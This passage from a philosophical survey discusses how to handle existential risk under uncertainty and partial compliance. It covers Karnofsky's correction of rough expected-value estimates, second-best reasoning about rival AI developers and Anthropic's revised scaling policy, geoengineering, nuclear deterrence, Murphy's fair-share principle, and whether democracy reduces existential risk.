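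MacAskill and Assadi propose a broader rule, to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that happen. They would give priority to "grand challenges", events in which our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The rule would have helped in the world-government case, but officials would need some idea of the value of the whole future to apply it. It is also harder for rival governments to agree on, because they can agree not to kill everyone but are unlikely to agree on which institutions should last forever.

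The forum post *Beyond Maxipok* suggests an addition that requires less knowledge. It estimates that we can usually make specific plans for less than 20 years ahead and can seldom predict the effects of our actions beyond 1,000 years. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent, which explains why people with limited foresight might focus on it. A society that reflects well enough to keep correcting its mistakes may also be an exception. The post recommends making such a society more likely, for example by encouraging honesty and cooperation, but warns against committing to a particular design now because we may leave out something important.

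This addition would count against the world government, since a society with less diversity and more authoritarian control is less likely to notice its mistakes. However, the post doesn't explain how much extra risk of extinction we should accept to keep a society able to correct itself. The ministry would still have to use its judgement to decide that case.

### Correcting rough estimates

Maxipok removes the size of the future from the calculation, but officials still have to estimate how much each project lowers the risk. They may get a figure like one in ten million by multiplying several guesses. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against trusting such figures. His opponents thought they could use a very rough estimate without adjusting it if it seemed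 as likely to be too low as too high.

Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second score more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handled this by effectively giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Three perfect reviews then give a beer a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it 4.70.

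Correction matters more when we compare many options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate usually leads to disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects are each worth 1, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.5, but the project we choose is still worth only 1. People who search hundreds of causes for the one with the highest expected value should expect a larger disappointment.

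Karnofsky's solution is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what we believed about such projects before we saw the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate is m, and its error is also normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The corrected estimate is

(μ/σ² + m/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, with less weight on the less certain one. GiveWell published a derivation of the formula by the scientist Dario Amodei, who illustrates it with men's heights. If heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and a very poor measurement with a standard deviation of 30 puts a man's height at 100 inches, our best estimate is 69.3 inches.

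Let 1 be the value of what the ministry could achieve by spending the same money on water. Suppose its prior for pandemic projects has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates a project at 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The corrected estimate is

(1 + 1,000/1,000²) ÷ (1 + 1/1,000²) ≈ 1.001.

The project now looks almost exactly as good as the water, rather than 1,000 times as good. If the ministry's prior had a mean of 0.5, the water would clearly look better.

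Lowering an estimate by a fixed factor discounts extreme claims far less than Karnofsky's formula does. If an advocate claims that a project is worth a billion but allows a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless, the expected value is still 100,000. With Karnofsky's formula, a claim of a billion with an equally large standard deviation barely moves the ministry's estimate above 1. Karnofsky uses this to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if we refuse. The formula gives the threat less weight as it becomes more extravagant.

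### What if a few projects are extraordinary?

A normal prior makes extraordinary successes almost impossible. If projects have a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a given project is worth more than 8 is about one in 800 billion. Yet the smallpox vaccination campaign surely did far more than eight times as much good as a typical project of the same cost. A heavy-tailed prior makes very high values rare but not practically impossible.

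A crude example shows the difference. Suppose one project in 2,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 0.5. The average is still almost exactly 1. The table shows the corrected value of a project estimated at 1,000, depending on how accurate the estimate is.

| Standard deviation of the error | Normal prior | Prior with rare extraordinary projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 1.01 | 114 |
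| 100 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the estimate is accurate to about 1%, but a ministry with the normal prior would still reduce it by almost 99%. This is unreasonable for anyone who thinks extraordinary projects exist. The second prior has a wider spread and a different shape, but shape matters by itself. A normal prior with the same mean and spread as the second one would still reduce the estimate in the third row to less than 50.

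A normal prior can lead someone to conclude that humanity doesn't have a long future. If humanity does have one, finding and deflecting a large asteroid could save an enormous number of lives at a modest cost. Someone certain that no project can be so effective would have to infer that humanity's future won't be long. Experience with ordinary charities can't justify that prediction.

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that we should correct rough estimates but denied that normal or log-normal priors suit cases like Pascal's mugging. A log-normal prior applies the bell curve to the logarithms of the values, which makes large successes much more likely than under a normal prior. With a log-normal prior centred on 1, an estimate of 1,000 falls to a median of about 32 if both the prior and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Karnofsky answered that such priors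 were more reasonable in these cases than Ord thought, and that most of his argument did not depend on them.

Karnofsky is right about the roughest estimates. In the top row of the table, the estimate makes little difference with either prior, because an error that large could easily produce a figure of 1,000 for a mediocre project. But the answer still depends on how common we think extraordinary projects are. A ministry that thought one project in 100 was worth 1,000 would value this one at about 17. Ord's objection matters more when the evidence improves, since a ministry with a normal prior would go on ignoring a project it had good reason to support.

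### From the formula back to judgement

Some readers pointed out that Karnofsky had argued only against calculating expected value badly, not against maximising it. Amodei agreed that expected value may be the right goal but thought it was often a poor working method. He compared using it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is possible in principle but would produce bad results if anyone tried it.

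Karnofsky doesn't usually want people to apply the formula either, because they can't state a reliable prior. He prefers heuristics, such as demanding more evidence when someone asks for a larger commitment, and trusting a conclusion more if several unrelated lines of analysis support it. The table gives some idea of how much the second heuristic can help. The average of eleven independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 1,000, is about as reliable as a single estimate with a standard deviation of 300. If that average is 1,000, the project's value rises from 1.3 to about 114 on the second prior. Averaging would help much less if the eleven estimates shared the same mistaken assumption.

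Karnofsky admits that relying on intuition can become an excuse for believing what we want. Another commenter objected that projects may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, which people often miss when they rely on intuition. This is a serious problem for existential risk, where a ministry relying only on intuition might treat a thousandfold difference between two tiny probabilities as unimportant.

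A good rule for people with limited time and knowledge should therefore use rough numbers to find large differences, without treating those numbers as precise. For example, the ministry could rank its projects by how much they lower existential risk. To prevent an advocate from winning the whole budget with an inflated guess, it could write down its prior before anyone presents an estimate, pay for a small independent study of the leading project, and release the remaining money only if that project still looked better than the water project after its estimate was corrected.

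For any option that later governments couldn't reverse, the ministry would also need to ask how it would affect a future in which humanity survives. New air filters would pass with little discussion because anyone can remove them. A permanent world government would need a much fuller assessment, including of how long the danger would last without it. If the ministry used robust satisficing, it could reject any option that falls below a minimum standard of political freedom in too many plausible futures.

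These precautions limit what the ministry spends on poorly supported projects, but not what it spends on a project when every check confirms its enormous benefits. If repeated independent studies confirmed that another rocket would do 1,000 times as much good as the water, a ministry that maximises expected value would again have reason to close the wells.

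## What should be done when others fail to do their part?

The health ministry can't correct other people's behaviour the way it can correct its own estimates. If a neighbouring state hides a weapons programme, or most foreign laboratories ignore the safety rules, new air filters at home will achieve much less than the ministry planned. Non-ideal theory is about what to do in such cases. Theories of justice may not need to discuss extinction until they reach non-ideal theory, because a world in which everyone did their duty would avoid many catastrophes.

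### Why climate justice leaves out extinction

McLaughlin (2024) makes this argument about climate change in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*. Activists often warn that climate change could cause human extinction, but philosophers who write about climate justice seldom mention the possibility. McLaughlin, who uses "existential risk" to mean only extinction, asks why.

The activists may be wrong that climate change threatens human survival. Toby Ord finds it hard to see how even 13°C of warming could do so directly, and MacAskill expects rich countries to adapt to 7 to 10°C. McLaughlin replies that few researchers have studied such high temperatures, and that warming could do its worst damage indirectly, by causing wars, spreading disease or making several strained societies collapse at once. He doesn't claim that extinction is likely. He also points out that the optimists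 made these claims recently, while philosophers of climate justice have ignored extinction for much longer.

His own explanation is that their theories start from what Simon Caney calls the "just target", the limit that climate change must not exceed. Caney suggests that climate change must not worsen inequality within or between generations, or at least that it must leave everyone with enough food, education and health care. Darrel Moellendorf holds that it must not slow the reduction of global poverty. Meeting even the least demanding of these targets would also prevent a catastrophe, so philosophers could go straight to asking who should pay, without considering catastrophe separately.

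Moellendorf thinks that more than 1.5°C of warming would be impermissible, but that the world will probably exceed this limit unless it uses geoengineering on a large scale. McLaughlin concludes that extinction may matter to climate justice after all, as part of a theory for a world in which many states don't do their duty.

This explanation fits climate change better than it fits some other dangers. An asteroid could kill everyone even if every person and government behaved perfectly, so an ideal theory has to cover asteroids from the start. Even with climate change, meeting an emissions target doesn't remove all the risk, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. If a set of emissions cuts would probably keep warming to 1.5°C but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of allowing 6°C, people who had all done their duty would still have to decide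 whether to accept that risk.

### Three uses for the threat of extinction

McLaughlin considers three ways to give extinction a role. One is to say that climate change wrongs humanity itself, as well as the people it harms. Johann Frick argues that humanity has value of its own because of its capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science, and that each generation has some reason to sustain it. On this view, extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much, because warming severe enough to end the species would also cause immense suffering, and our duties to prevent that suffering are much weightier. He also worries that a list of humanity's best qualities will reflect one culture's idea of progress, and many of the peoples whom climate change harms most have already suffered from other people's ideas of progress.

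Both objections are reasonable when applied to climate change, but the objection about suffering is weaker for a danger that might end the species painlessly, such as a sudden loss of fertility.

Samuel Scheffler draws a different argument from that example. Suppose we learned that everyone had become infertile, so humanity would end when the people now alive died of natural causes. Scheffler thinks we would lose interest in much of what we do, including activities that have nothing to do with the future. If so, whoever threatens humanity's survival also threatens our ability to find our own lives worthwhile.

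McLaughlin objects that many people already believe climate change threatens humanity, and they haven't lost interest in everything. A 2021 survey of young people found that distress about the climate was associated with a belief that humanity is doomed. But the respondents' fear and anger hadn't generally turned into complete despair, and McLaughlin adds that they were probably also afraid for themselves and their families. The survey is weak evidence against Scheffler, since he describes people who are certain humanity is about to end. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can still hope their work will outlast them.

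McLaughlin finds using the threat of extinction to justify resistance the most promising option. Andreas Malm, who defends sabotaging fossil fuel infrastructure, argues that we must balance property rights against a "weight which must tend towards the infinite". McLaughlin points out that activists may not need such a weight to justify breaking the law in uncivil ways. Rawls expected protesters to act openly and accept punishment only in nearly just societies, and a state that contributes heavily to climate change hardly qualifies. The threat of extinction would therefore mainly affect how far protesters may go.

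If the weight really approaches infinity, it can justify any tactic. It would support killing an oil executive as easily as it supports Malm's proposal to let down the tyres of large cars. This is the black hole challenge again, applied to tactics instead of spending. Malm does limit his tactics, but that limit comes from his refusal to harm people, not from the size of the danger.

McLaughlin also reports the objection that militant acts by a small group could drive away supporters a mass movement needs. He leaves open whether this would happen. If it did, sabotage would increase the danger, so the greater the danger, the harder sabotage would be to justify.

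### The second best

When others fail to do their part, it may be a mistake for each of us to keep doing what we would do in an ideal world. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* that the same approach is often a mistake in economics. An economy does as well as it can when it meets several conditions at once. If one of them cannot be met, meeting the rest is generally no longer best.

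Suppose one company makes all the paint in a country and pollutes a river in the process. It keeps the price high by making less paint than people want. An ideal government would tax the pollution and break up the monopoly. A government that can't tax the pollution may do better to leave the monopoly alone, since competing companies would make more paint and pollute the river more.

Now imagine a careful and a reckless developer working on the same dangerous technology. If both hold back until they have solved the safety problems, there is a 1% risk that the technology kills everyone. If both proceed, the risk is 5%. If only the careful one holds back, the risk is 8%, because the reckless one takes the lead and the careful one can no longer influence how others build the technology.

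Ideally, both developers would hold back. But if the reckless one will proceed regardless, the careful one increases the risk by three percentage points by holding back. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that is 240 million more expected deaths.

Suppose instead that the risk is 4% when only the careful developer holds back, perhaps because the technology then develops more slowly and governments have time to prepare. Holding back alone would save 80 million lives in expectation. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that doing one's part doesn't necessarily help, but it can't establish which figure is right.

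If the careful developer doesn't know whether the figure is 4% or 8%, it should hold back only if it is more than 75% confident in the lower one. It should also ask whether the reckless developer might follow its example. If there is a probability q that the reckless developer will hold back as well, and the risk is 8% when it doesn't, the overall risk from holding back is

q × 1% + (1 − q) × 8% = 8% − 7q%.

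This is below 5% when q is more than 3/7, or about 43%. Even a developer that trusts the 8% figure should therefore hold back if it has a fairly good chance of persuading the other. Better still, it could offer to hold back if the other does the same and lets inspectors check.

Whether the careful developer moves away from the ideal by proceeding depends on how we describe the situation. It does if we count the developers who hold back, since the ideal is two and proceeding reduces the number from one to none. But proceeding also lowers the risk from 8% to 5%, which is closer to the ideal of 1%. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state may always be the one closest to the ideal, provided that we describe states by the features that are valuable in themselves and that more of each is always better. Survival is plausibly such a feature, while a company's restraint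 is valuable mostly for its effects.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from policies to moral principles. For example, a principle that scientists should publish everything might be right among people who would never misuse the research, but it doesn't follow that we should adopt it when some readers are looking for ways to build a biological weapon.

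### When both developers think they are careful

So far, one developer really is more careful than the other. But suppose each believes that it is the careful one. Each then compares 5% with 8% and decides to proceed, so humanity faces a 5% risk when it could have faced 1%. This can happen even if neither developer is lying and both would prefer that everyone hold back.

Each developer could easily come to believe that it is the more careful one, because it knows its own precautions in detail and learns about the other's mostly through finished products and accidents. The belief is also profitable, since it allows the company to continue, and employees who don't share it may leave. If the reason for proceeding is that the more careful developer ought to lead, at most one of them is right to proceed. Both could be right only if the danger came from either one leading unopposed.

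A developer can test its reasoning by imagining its rival making the same argument with the same figures. If it would reject the argument from its rival, it needs evidence about how they differ that an outsider could check. Small errors in the estimate matter because the argument supports proceeding at 5.5% but holding back at 4.5%.

The AI company Anthropic made an argument like the careful developer's when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its models acceptable, although they allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if it paused while developers with weak protections went ahead, the world could become less safe. For its most capable models, it now promises to delay if it has a significant lead,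 or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It makes no such promise if a reckless competitor is close behind. Karnofsky (2026), who led the change after joining the company, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity, and that under the old policy he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. That pressure is a good reason to want outsiders to check the figures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that one company can't solve the problem alone, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change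 as an excuse. They add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This seems right, since in the example nobody can get from 5% to 1% alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has included a statement that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but not a promise to do so.

### Geoengineering as a lesser evil

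Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's systems to reduce climate change or its effects. A government could, for example, spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight back into space. Hardly anyone would propose this if the world had cut its emissions in time.

One argument for researching geoengineering appeals to a future emergency. If we continue to emit too much, people in 2070 may have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so we should develop it now to give them that choice.

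McLaughlin reports an objection from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that such talk of emergencies can be a way of avoiding the ordinary standards of justification. Gardiner also points out that, unlike with an approaching asteroid, the generation making the argument is causing the emergency and could still prevent it. That generation has an obvious motive for finding the argument convincing, because a little research is much cheaper than large emissions cuts. And if we really expect to leave people in 2070 with such a choice, we probably owe them far more than research, such as money for adaptation and homes for refugees.

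Morrow and Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, defend some geoengineering without claiming that an emergency suspends the usual rules. They start from the idea that some acts make no sense in a perfectly just world. Nobody there could punish a criminal or defend a victim, because there would be no crimes. Yet we don't think punishment and defence are always wrong. So the fact that an ideal world would have no use for geoengineering isn't enough to show that geoengineering is wrong.

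One proposal is that a policy must pass two tests. It must not cause harm and injustice out of proportion to the injustice it relieves, and it must be more just than any politically feasible alternative. An alternative is feasible if its advocates would have a reasonable chance of getting it adopted after making the effort morality requires of them. A government therefore can't dismiss emissions cuts as unrealistic after barely trying to make them.

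The second test partly answers Gardiner, but Morrow and Svoboda define a better alternative as one with a higher ratio of injustice relieved to injustice caused. This gives strange results. Suppose one policy prevents a million deaths and causes 50,000, while another prevents 1,000 and causes 10. The second has a ratio of 100, compared with 20 for the first. If a government could adopt only one, choosing the higher ratio would mean leaving 999,000 people to die. It would be better to compare how much injustice remains under each policy, including the injustice it causes, and still ask whether the people it harms could reasonably object.

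The test of proportion also rules out very little when extinction is at stake. If we count 10^16 future lives, a policy that caused a drought killing a billion people would be proportionate if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million. Almost any form of geoengineering that reduced the risk at all could pass. We must then rely mostly on the comparison with other policies, which rules out causing the drought if we could reduce the risk by the same amount without it.

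### Removing carbon and reflecting sunlight

Morrow and Svoboda's tests support some techniques much more than others. They most strongly support removing carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting forests or building machines that capture the gas. This would reduce warming and ocean acidification, and most side effects would be local. But costs rise with scale, and large projects could displace poor people or raise food prices. Morrow and Svoboda therefore support a modest programme alongside the largest emissions cuts that are politically feasible.

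They are more cautious about a plan to reduce poverty by letting carbon dioxide exceed a safe level now and removing the excess later. In 2010 about 1.2 billion people had no electricity, and rich countries seem unwilling to pay for enough clean energy. Poor countries can grow faster by burning more fossil fuels, but this adds to climate change. Removing the carbon later might allow them to escape poverty without causing lasting damage, if someone shows that the technology works at an enormous scale without disproportionate harm.

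The plan also requires people in the second half of the century to remove the carbon dioxide. Morrow and Svoboda reply that those people will have an incentive to do so, since otherwise they will suffer from the warming. But some of the effects of carbon dioxide last for hundreds or thousands of years, so each generation would pay the full cost of removal and leave much of the benefit to its successors. People today are in a similar position, and they haven't cut their emissions in time. Anyone who proposes a plan that relies on later generations being more dutiful than we are should give some reason to expect that they will be.

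Reflecting sunlight is cheaper, and a powerful state or a small coalition could do it without everyone's agreement, which makes it politically feasible but also unjust. It could reduce rainfall in places such as the Sahel or South Asia, where people would have little say in the decision. A worldwide agreement would be fairer but much harder to reach. If the spraying stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide levels were still high, the planet would warm very quickly, so later governments would have to continue it or end it gradually. Morrow and Svoboda find only weak support for policies of this kind.

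Their defence is also mostly unavailable to the countries that are able to reflect sunlight. A rich country that has refused to cut its own emissions can't treat that refusal as an unfortunate circumstance. A low-lying island state that emits almost nothing can truthfully say that other countries' failures have left it in danger, but Morrow and Svoboda expect powerful states to stop small ones from spraying against their wishes.

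### Rawls on nuclear weapons

Rawls applied his non-ideal theory to nuclear deterrence in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought that peoples who respect one another's rights have no reason to go to war, so they could ban nuclear weapons and enforce the ban fairly easily. But he argued that as long as some regimes refuse to follow reasonable international rules, other countries need to keep some nuclear weapons to deter these "outlaw states" and to make sure they don't obtain or use such weapons themselves.

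This is second-best reasoning, and again the answer depends on the probabilities and the number of deaths. Suppose that if the law-abiding countries disarm, an outlaw state has a 0.3% chance each year of launching a nuclear attack that kills a million people, and that if they keep their weapons, the chance falls to 0.1%. Deterrence then saves an expected 2,000 lives a year.

But someone might launch the deterrent by mistake and start a war that kills 100 million people. Keeping the weapons saves lives overall only if the yearly chance of such a mistake is less than one in 50,000. If the war would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the chance must be less than one in four million, and if we also count the loss of 10^16 future lives, less than one in five trillion. No one can show that a nuclear arsenal is that safe. On these assumptions, giving more weight to extinction weakens the case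 for deterrence.

Many supporters of deterrence would reject the assumptions. They think that without deterrence the great powers would be more likely to fight, and would quickly rebuild their arsenals once they did. If disarming makes a war that kills everyone more likely than keeping the weapons does, concern about extinction becomes a reason to keep them. Rawls's argument doesn't settle this, because he compares a world with outlaw states to one without them, while the ministries that control the weapons have to choose between keeping them and disarming in a world that has outlaw states.

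Rawls's argument also supports keeping only "some" weapons. A few dozen warheads on submarines might deter an outlaw state and would be far less likely to end civilisation than the thousands that the United States and Russia each have.

Even a small arsenal raises a moral difficulty. Rawls held that armies must not attack civilians directly except in a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's situation early in the Second World War, and he condemned the bombing of Hiroshima. By this standard, a country that deters its enemies by threatening their cities is threatening to do something that would almost always be wrong. It could instead target only military sites, but many of those are near cities.

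As with the two developers, a government that others call an outlaw will usually see itself as the one under threat. Rawls improves on letting each state judge itself by giving criteria such as aggression and human rights violations. But states still have to apply these criteria to their enemies, and the Security Council can't do it for them when a permanent member is one of the parties.

### Does someone else's failure enlarge your share?

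Second-best reasoning helps us decide which act would do the most good when others fail. We also need to know how much we have to sacrifice to do it. Valentini's cases of partial compliance suggested that no single answer fits every scheme. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy nevertheless gives a single answer for duties to do good. He thinks that people may sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone complied, but that they are not required to.

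Murphy limits how much we have to give up, and leaves us to find the best way to use it. When only ten of the forty countries paid for the disease network, each of the ten still owed only its original share. But if the network can't work with so little money, the ten should spend it on something else, such as vaccines.

Under Murphy's principle, a country that had given its share could stop, however great the remaining danger. This seems to answer the black hole challenge, but the share depends on how much everyone ought to give under full compliance, which the principle doesn't determine by itself. Each country owes 2% of its income if the best worldwide effort against existential risk would take 2% of everyone's income, but half if a maximiser who counts 10^16 future lives concludes that the effort would take half.

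The principle seems fair when people can repair the damage later. If ten countries fund a network to detect outbreaks and one stops paying, the network will miss some outbreaks that year. The other nine can shame the defaulter, cover the gap the next year, or withhold their data until it pays what it owes.

Suppose an asteroid is on course to kill everyone. Deflecting it costs €1 billion, so ten equally rich countries owe €100 million each. One refuses. The other nine could complete the mission by paying about €111 million each, but on Murphy's principle none of them has to pay more than its original €100 million. It is hard to believe that they would do nothing wrong by letting humanity die to save about €11 million each.

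A defender of Murphy could say that governments would obviously pay to save themselves. That is true, but it doesn't help if the asteroid is due in 300 years and the only possible launch date is next year. The defender could also say that governments have special duties to protect their own citizens, and that Murphy's limit applies only to a general duty to do good. This is a better reply for people now alive, but it works for people in the distant future only if governments have special duties to them too.

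A more convincing response separates the duty to pay from the question of who should ultimately bear the cost. The nine countries can pay the extra €11 million each and then demand it back from the tenth. Their complaint of unfairness is justified, but they can pursue it only if somebody survives. When a modest extra payment would prevent irreversible harm, they should make it before settling who owes what.

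If they announce this in advance, however, every country has a reason to be the one that refuses, and if several refuse, the mission may fail. The nine could instead promise to cover a limited shortfall, for example by paying up to €125 million each as long as at least eight countries contribute. Eight payments of that size would raise the full €1 billion. If only seven countries contribute and they can afford €143 million each, they should still fund the mission despite the limit, but a government that admits this beforehand makes it more likely that only seven will contribute.

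Paying more helps in this case because the mission lacks only money. The careful developer who faces an 8% risk if it holds back alone can't reduce the danger by making a larger sacrifice of the same kind. In the version where the risk is 4%, holding back alone would reduce the danger but might destroy the developer's business, whereas holding back together with its rival would have cost it only a few months' profit. If the developer's duty were only to do good, Murphy's principle would excuse it from holding back. But by proceeding, the developer would add to the danger itself, rather than just decline work that others left undone. It would raise the risk from 4% to 5%, which adds 80 million deaths in expectation, and it can't justify that by saying it has already done its fair share of good.

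## Should institutions be designed from an ideal or improved by trial?

A government with enough power and good judgment could make both the careful and the reckless developer hold back. Better institutions could solve many problems that one company or one generous country can't solve alone, but philosophers disagree about how to find them. Rawls worked out principles for a just society and judged institutions by those principles. Others would have societies try different arrangements and keep the ones that work, but this method is harder to defend if one of the trials could end humanity.

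### The original position

Rawls chose his principles with a thought experiment called the original position. Representatives, whom he calls the parties, must agree on principles of justice for the society they will all live in. They decide behind a "veil of ignorance", so they don't know whether the people they represent are rich or poor, talented or untalented, and can't favour them. They also don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and politics.

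Rawls argued that the parties would agree on two principles. One gives everybody the same basic liberties, including an equal vote and equal access to public office. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off. Because equal political liberty is one of the basic liberties, justice requires democracy.

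Rawls never discussed existential risk. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (Porter and Gibbons 2024) argues that the parties in his original position would care about it a great deal, since no generation would want its ancestors to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. Rawls accepted that meeting people's basic needs comes before even the basic liberties, because people can't use their liberties without food or safety.

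Someone who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic can still accept this argument, because it doesn't add up the welfare of 10^16 future people. It doesn't depend on future generations either. If Ord is roughly right that the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is one in six, the parties have reason to worry about the people they represent, whenever those people live.

### Doubts about democracy

Porter and Gibbons then describe three weaknesses of democratic decisions. The first is voter ignorance. Someone who spends fifty hours studying pandemic policy before an election will almost certainly not change the result, so most people sensibly spend the time on something else.

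Voters also have little reason to think carefully about what they do know. Voting on a foolish opinion about vaccines does a voter almost no harm, while giving up the opinion may lose them friends. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality. Finally, elections encourage short-termism. Politicians gain from benefits that voters can see before the next election, and they can leave the burdens to people who are too young to vote or not yet born. They win few votes by stockpiling masks that nobody will need for twenty years.

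People neglect distant dangers under every form of government, but Porter and Gibbons think that elections make this worse. They therefore doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Nobody knows which system would, because societies have tried only a small fraction of the possibilities, and the best one may differ from country to country. The parties therefore have a reason to drop the requirement of democracy and adopt "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems as well. Candidates include epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed citizens, and lottocracy, which picks lawmakers by lot. Any such system would have to respect freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and the rest of Rawls's principles, which rules out dictatorship.

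They don't claim to know which system minimises existential risk, or even claim that democracy fails to do so. They claim only that the parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement, which other reasons could outweigh. The most important is Rawls's view that political equality supports citizens' self-respect, which they don't try to assess.

These caveats make the argument hard to refute but also rather weak. It is equally doubtful whether freedom of speech always minimises existential risk, since it might let someone publish instructions for making a virus. By the same reasoning, the parties have some reason to drop freedom of speech, and Porter and Gibbons accept that other liberties might have to be given up. To decide anything, the parties would need to know how likely the alternatives are to do better or worse than democracy, and by how much.

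Rawls's parties are also cautious and pay special attention to the worst position they might end up in. Under an epistocracy, that could mean living under rulers who ignore them and whom they can't vote out. Porter and Gibbons answer that their version of the principles allows only those political inequalities that benefit everyone, including people with less power. But somebody has to judge whether people with less power really benefit, and those people would have the least say in who that is.

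Porter and Gibbons seem right to argue that Rawls idealised people's sense of justice but not their intelligence. In his "well-ordered" society, nearly everyone acts justly, but he assumed that people would still have incomplete knowledge and limited attention, and that anxiety and bias would distort their judgement. His ideal theory therefore has to take into account some of the human limits that call for pragmatic reasoning.

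### Can a crowd of ignorant voters be wise?

Epistemic democrats believe that a large group can decide well even if its members know little. Some rely on the Condorcet jury theorem. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. A panel of 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time does about equally well.

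But if each of the 10,001 has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority's chance falls to 2%. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below 50% on many important questions, including existential risk. They add that the right answer is often not on the ballot, and that voters don't decide independently. Other epistemic democrats point out that a diverse group can outperform a group of experts, but this too requires its members to be minimally competent.

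Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the long-term future may be so hard to predict that experts aren't much better at it than anyone else, which would be a reason to rely on large and diverse groups. Relying on such groups works only if people do at least slightly better than chance. If everyone, experts included, is right 49% of the time, a single expert is much more likely to be right than a majority of 10,001 people.

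The historical record looks better for democracy. Democracies tend to be richer than other countries, suffer fewer famines and rarely fight one another. Schmidt and Barrett also cite an index of how well governments pursue long-term goals, which has a strong positive correlation with democracy. Porter and Gibbons reply that liberal institutions such as courts and free markets may deserve the credit, and that today's non-democracies are mostly authoritarian, unlike the liberal society without equal votes that they want to try. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the record proves that democracy is best, but it also means that the case for their alternative rests mostly on theory.

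Porter and Gibbons are less convincing about democratic reform. Reformers have proposed constitutional protection for future generations, an ombudsman to enforce it, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and chambers of randomly chosen citizens, some with a mandate to represent the future. Porter and Gibbons object that constitutional protection might merely replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism, and that youth quotas and weighted votes already violate political equality. They think the random chambers would do most to reduce ignorance, because members could question experts and deliberate at length. But they object that these chambers would mostly be advisory, and that a chamber that screened out the most ignorant citizens might do better. The first objection is weak because a democracy could give a random chamber real powers, and the second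 is weak because some alternative might do better than any proposed institution.

### Institutions that get better at getting better

Schmidt and Barrett focus more on how institutions change than on which institutions are best. They distinguish targeted reforms, which address a particular danger or goal, from broad ones, which improve a society's ability to deal with whatever happens. They also distinguish urgent reforms, which a government could adopt now, from patient ones, which may take generations. Instead of a blueprint, they propose making institutions "better at getting better" through experiments and learning, which is a broad and patient reform.

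Waiting for slow improvements is risky if the danger is already here. Suppose humanity runs a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. A new pandemic agency would lower this to 0.15% at once. A programme to improve how governments learn would have no effect for thirty years, then lower it to 0.1% permanently. If we can fund only one, the agency gives us a better chance of surviving any period up to about sixty years, and the learning programme does better over longer periods. So if most of the danger will pass within a few decades, the government should set up the agency.

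Both reforms concern governments, and Schmidt and Barrett think the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals, partly because institutions can have more impact. The United States government, for example, planned to spend about $6 trillion in 2022, far more than any donor could. Good institutions also help with almost every large problem, from pandemics to wars. They last, too, partly because broad political participation tends to spread economic opportunity, which in turn protects participation. New technology may make them last even longer.

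Their other reasons are about morality. An individual may have no noticeable effect on a problem that millions of people cause together, while institutions exist partly to coordinate those millions. The worry about tiny probabilities also applies less to institutions. A single ministry might dismiss its own small contribution, but an international body that directed a million such ministries could halve a 20% risk. Individuals can also object that a demanding duty to the future leaves too little room for their own lives and families. This objection doesn't apply to institutions, because they have no families and we expect their officials not to favour their own.

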